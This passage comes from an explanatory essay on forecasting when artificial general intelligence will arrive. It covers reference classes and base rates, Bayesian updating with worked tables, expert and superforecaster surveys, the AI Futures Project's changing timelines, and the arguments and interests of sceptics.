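The usual reply is that the old predictions did not rest on measured trends. Sarma and colleagues note that most were informal and had vague targets that nobody tracked systematically. In 1965, Herbert Simon had a few impressive programs to go on, but no graph of what machines could do from year to year. Today's forecasters have seven years of time-horizon data and many benchmark results.

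This reply weakens the sceptic's base rate without supplying a better one. Kurzweil and Moravec did use measured trends, though in computing power rather than ability, and Kurzweil's main deadline for human-level AI, 2029, has not yet passed. Nobody has a set of past AGI forecasts based on measured ability, because such measurements are new. Measured trends can also mislead, as when the speed of airliners rose steadily for three decades and then stopped rising. METR's trend may not hold for other kinds of work.

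### Which reference class is right?

AGI belongs to all of these classes. It is a goal that researchers have not reached in 70 years, a product of fast and steady trends, a technology that might transform the economy, and the subject of many failed predictions. People tend to choose the class that supports what they already believe, and probability theory has no rule for choosing the correct one.

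A good reference class contains many cases that closely resemble the one in question, but here the two requirements conflict. Farmer and Lafond have thousands of forecasts, but these are about the costs of ordinary products. The changes in economic growth resemble the arrival of AGI more closely, but there have been only two.

Cost trends and Gott's rule are also used to estimate whether AI progress will continue, while Laplace's rule is used to estimate whether AGI will arrive. To turn the first kind of estimate into the second, a forecaster needs the chance that continued progress would produce AGI. If there is an even chance that five more years of the trend would lead to AGI, the 58 percent chance of the trend lasting that long becomes a 29 percent chance of AGI. If the chance is one in ten, the result is about 6 percent. No base rate gives the chance that continued progress would produce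 AGI, because it depends on how much of human work resembles the tasks AI is already good at.

A forecaster can still use several reference classes and see how much the answers differ. Counting years gives a 0.3 to 12.3 percent chance of AGI in the next ten years, and counting compute can give 20 percent or more. None of these figures makes AGI within a decade more likely than not, but all but the lowest are too high to dismiss for an event this important.

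### Combining a base rate with evidence

A base rate gives a forecaster a starting estimate, which statisticians call a prior. Bayes' rule shows how much AI's progress should change it. The forecaster starts with the prior odds, which are the chance that AGI is near divided by the chance that it is not, and multiplies them by how many times more likely that progress would be if AGI were near than if it were not.

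Suppose a forecaster thinks AI's progress since 2019 had an 80 percent chance of happening if AGI is less than ten years away and a 4 percent chance if it is further away. That progress is then 20 times as likely in the first case, which multiplies the prior odds by 20. A prior of 2.6 percent rises to about 35 percent (odds of 0.027 become 0.54), and a prior of 12.3 percent rises to about 74 percent (odds of 0.14 become 2.8).

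The factor of 20 is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the true one. The next table shows how much depends on it.

| How much likelier the evidence is if AGI is near | Prior of 0.3% | Prior of 2.6% | Prior of 12.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.6% | 5% | 22% |
| 5 times | 1.6% | 12% | 41% |
| 20 times | 6% | 35% | 74% |
| 100 times | 25% | 73% | 93% |

People who disagree about the factor mostly disagree about how likely this much progress would be if AGI were far away. Someone who thinks AI could easily master programming and mathematics and then struggle for decades with other work might put that chance at 40 percent instead of 4. That lowers the factor to 2, which raises a prior of 2.6 percent to only 5 percent. Someone who thinks the same abilities underlie most mental work would find such a long delay surprising and choose a much larger factor.

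Someone who starts from Laplace's rule would need evidence about 7 times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not to reach an even chance of AGI within ten years. The ratio would have to be 37 for someone who starts from Davidson's best guess of 1 in 300, and about 300 for someone who starts from 1 in 3,000.

Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If they used the growth of compute to set the prior, they can't use it again to update. They can multiply factors only if the pieces of evidence are independent, and AI's various gains from reasoning models are not. Counted once, with a factor of 20, these gains would raise a prior of 2.6 percent to 35 percent. If a forecaster treated two of them as separate evidence worth a factor of 20 each, the combined factor would be 400 and the result would be 92 percent.

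## What do researchers and forecasters expect now?

Forecasts of human-level AI now range from 2027 to the next century. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest AGI forecasts from LEAP, its regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes the survey of 421 people whose short-term predictions were fairly accurate. Sarma and colleagues report the figure from the forecasting site Metaculus. Lifland and colleagues published the AI Futures Project's latest forecast on November 10.

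| Source | Forecasters | Asked | Milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| AI Digest | Mostly people who follow AI closely | November 2024 to January 2025 | AI better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Sarma and colleagues | Metaculus users | Early 2026 | AGI, by the site's own criteria | about 2033 |
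| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts | April to May 2026 | AGI, strictly defined | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters | April to May 2026 | AGI, strictly defined | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

### How the question changes the answer

The two dates from the 2023 survey are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when they expected HLMI, which covers every task, and others when they expected machines to be able to do every job better and more cheaply than human workers. These questions are nearly the same, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

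Sarma and colleagues say that full automation also requires companies to adopt the machines. But survey respondents were told to consider only what was feasible, so most of the gap must come from the wording. Perhaps people who read "every occupation" picture a surgeon's or a plumber's whole working day, while those who read "every task" think of the short exercises that AI already does well.

Sarma and colleagues report that, even with the same definition of HLMI, different framings can shift the forecast date by ten to fifteen years. For example, people asked for the chance of HLMI by a given year tend to imply later dates than people asked for the year in which the chance reaches a given level.

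The analysts' choices also affect the median. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's three points and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95, 90, 40, 15 and 10 percent. An analyst who averages these answers gets 50 percent, and would report 2047 as the date of an even chance. One who takes the middle answer, 40 percent, would report a later year.

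The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than a similar 2022 survey's. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which probably explains much of the change. But AI Impacts notes that it invited researchers from six publication venues in 2023 and from only two before, so the samples are not quite comparable.

### What LEAP's 2050 means

LEAP's definition of AGI is demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

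The 2050 date assumes that most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert put the chance of this at 80 percent. The Institute then asked when this would happen if it did, and the median answers were a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying each by 80 percent gives overall chances of about 20, 40 and 60 percent, which means the overall chance reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. This is approximate, since the median answers to the two questions need not come from the same people.

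Forecasts that use a lower standard give much earlier dates. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's work on text-based tasks from real occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI succeeded roughly 60 percent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will do most text-based tasks at a "minimally sufficient" quality 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030. Even then, AI could still be well short of LEAP's definition, because minimally sufficient work is not as good as a top professional's.

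The Metaculus community's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecasting site needs criteria that someone can check, and that these are usually easier to meet than broader ideas of AGI. This partly explains why Metaculus dates are early.

Some forecasters don't define AGI at all. In his annual *State of AI Report*, published in October, the investor Nathan Benaich makes nine predictions for the next twelve months. The last is simply "AGI 2027". Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that nobody will be able to grade it. Benaich grades his own predictions, and counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

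### How quickly surveys go out of date

The LEAP survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. When it opened, the longest 80 percent time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

The same experts gave 2030 as the median date for an 80 percent horizon of eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours is about 1.4 doublings, which at METR's two growth rates would take six to nine months from the preview's release in April. AI would then reach eight hours between October 2026 and January 2027. The experts must either have expected the trend to slow sharply or not have extrapolated it.

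Surveys of AI researchers have the same problem. The median respondent to Grace's next survey, in December 2024, expected AI to take decades longer than it did to solve a Millennium Prize problem.

LEAP's panelists have, on average, slightly raised their forecasts of AI's impact. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them in summer 2025, and again in spring 2026, to rate AI's impact by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale. Electricity, a "technology of the century", is level 8, and agriculture is level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

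### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts much more often. Its milestones are:

- *Automated Coder:* an AI worth more to the leading company for writing code than all its human software engineers.
- *Superhuman AI researcher:* a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI.
- *Top-expert-dominating AI:* AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which could automate all white-collar work.

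The table gives the median dates of two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The January dates were later than the group's earlier ones. When the group published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Lifland's median was 2030 for a superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than the Automated Coder. In December 2025, the group replaced its model with one that put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had. The later date came mainly from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before then.

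In April the dates moved earlier again, for several reasons given in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). METR's new set of tasks showed a faster trend, and the latest models had kept up with it, so two forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 percent time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change rests on his judgement of how hard the remaining work was, which nobody can check against METR's data.

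By August, the AI Futures Project had two more ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Both gave dates close to the one from time horizons, and the forecasts hardly changed. The group said its dates assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. LEAP's question has no such condition, so the panel's dates should allow for regulation, wars and recessions.

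METR then estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled, mostly because of AI. A year before, the group had lowered its estimate of this kind of early speed-up. In August, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029. Now everyone in the group thinks one will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

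Lifland and colleagues used several methods to reach the 2027 date. A straight-line extrapolation of the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives the second half of 2027. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. These methods are only partly independent, because most rely on METR's investigation or on Anthropic's data about itself. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, as nostalgebraist argues, most of the methods would give later dates.

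The group's full model gives the earliest date, February 2027. Lifland and colleagues got that date by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. Very few of the August simulations had met that condition. Because the model was so wrong about the present, it may also be wrong about the future, even in the few runs that match. Lifland and colleagues could not settle on why the model had failed. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they think any errors are very unlikely to change their main conclusions.

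### The disagreement that remains

Different definitions can't explain the large gap between the AI Futures Project's forecasts and LEAP's. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as hard to achieve as LEAP's AGI. Yet the AI Futures Project gives it a 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028, while the median LEAP expert's answers imply about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. METR's report came out after the LEAP survey, but the two sets of forecasts were already far apart in the spring.

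Sarma and colleagues found more generally that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed about half of the variation in experts' forecasts on LEAP's first questions to each expert's own uncertainty, and the other half to disagreement between experts.

Sarma and colleagues think the central dispute is whether developers can reach AGI by scaling up current methods. There is little evidence to settle it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts disagree about whether reasoning models' gains will extend beyond mathematics and programming, and most research on those gains covers only these two fields. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away.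 The two disagree mainly about how well benchmark scores predict performance on other work.

Forecasters' records can't settle it either. Sarma and colleagues point out that no AGI forecast has yet been resolved in a way that would let anyone check whether events a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time. Skill at forecasting other questions may not carry over to AGI. Superforecasters have the best general record, but Todd found that they had underestimated recent AI progress more than the experts had.

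### What would change the sceptics' minds

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they have no model of how the world works, no grounding in the senses and no real ability to plan. He wants to build systems that learn by watching the world and predicting, in abstract terms, what will happen, instead of predicting the next piece of text. His objection is mainly to the method, since he said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer. If a system built around a language model could plan and act competently in unfamiliar physical surroundings, that would be strong evidence against his view.

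In December 2024, Gary Marcus made an unusually specific bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI can arguably do the last already. Judging several of the others is a matter of taste, so the judges may disagree about who has won.

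Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make people reconsider a late date for human-level general intelligence. The first is AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own, which it can now often do when the results are easy to check, but much less reliably when they are not. The second is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's internal figures might show how close that is, but outsiders can't see most of the evidence METR used.

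Neither sign would do much to persuade people like Erdil, who doubt that progress in software carries over to other work. They would presumably need to see AI do ordinary office jobs for months, learning from colleagues and mistakes as a new employee does.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mainly doubt that AI will change the economy quickly, so a new model would be unlikely to change their minds by itself. A sharp rise in national productivity would be better evidence against their view.

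### Who has an interest in the answer

AI companies raise money on the promise of AGI, and Benaich, who forecast "AGI 2027", runs a fund that invests in AI companies. Some people treat the companies' spending as evidence that AGI is near, since they are risking their own money. Sarma and colleagues reply that the firms investing the most are often the ones making the boldest forecasts, so the spending and the forecasts are not independent. A company might also invest heavily without believing that AGI is close, because it doesn't want a rival to get there first.

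The AI Futures Project has a different stake, since an early date makes its case for slowing AI more urgent. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it began calling in July for superintelligence to be delayed until 2040, and the November forecast came with a plea to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI. In the group's favour, in 2025 it changed its forecast to later dates, even though this weakened its message and made it easier to criticise.

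Sceptics have interests too. LeCun left Meta to start a company that is developing his alternative to language models, and Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticising deep learning. Academic researchers may overrate the promise of their own field. In a survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), which did not cover timing, 51 percent of AI researchers said that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24 percent disagreed.

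Even the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues has some connection to the industry, because models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the text under the direction of RAND's researchers. The researchers corrected invented citations and overconfident claims, and saw no sign that the models' errors favored either side.
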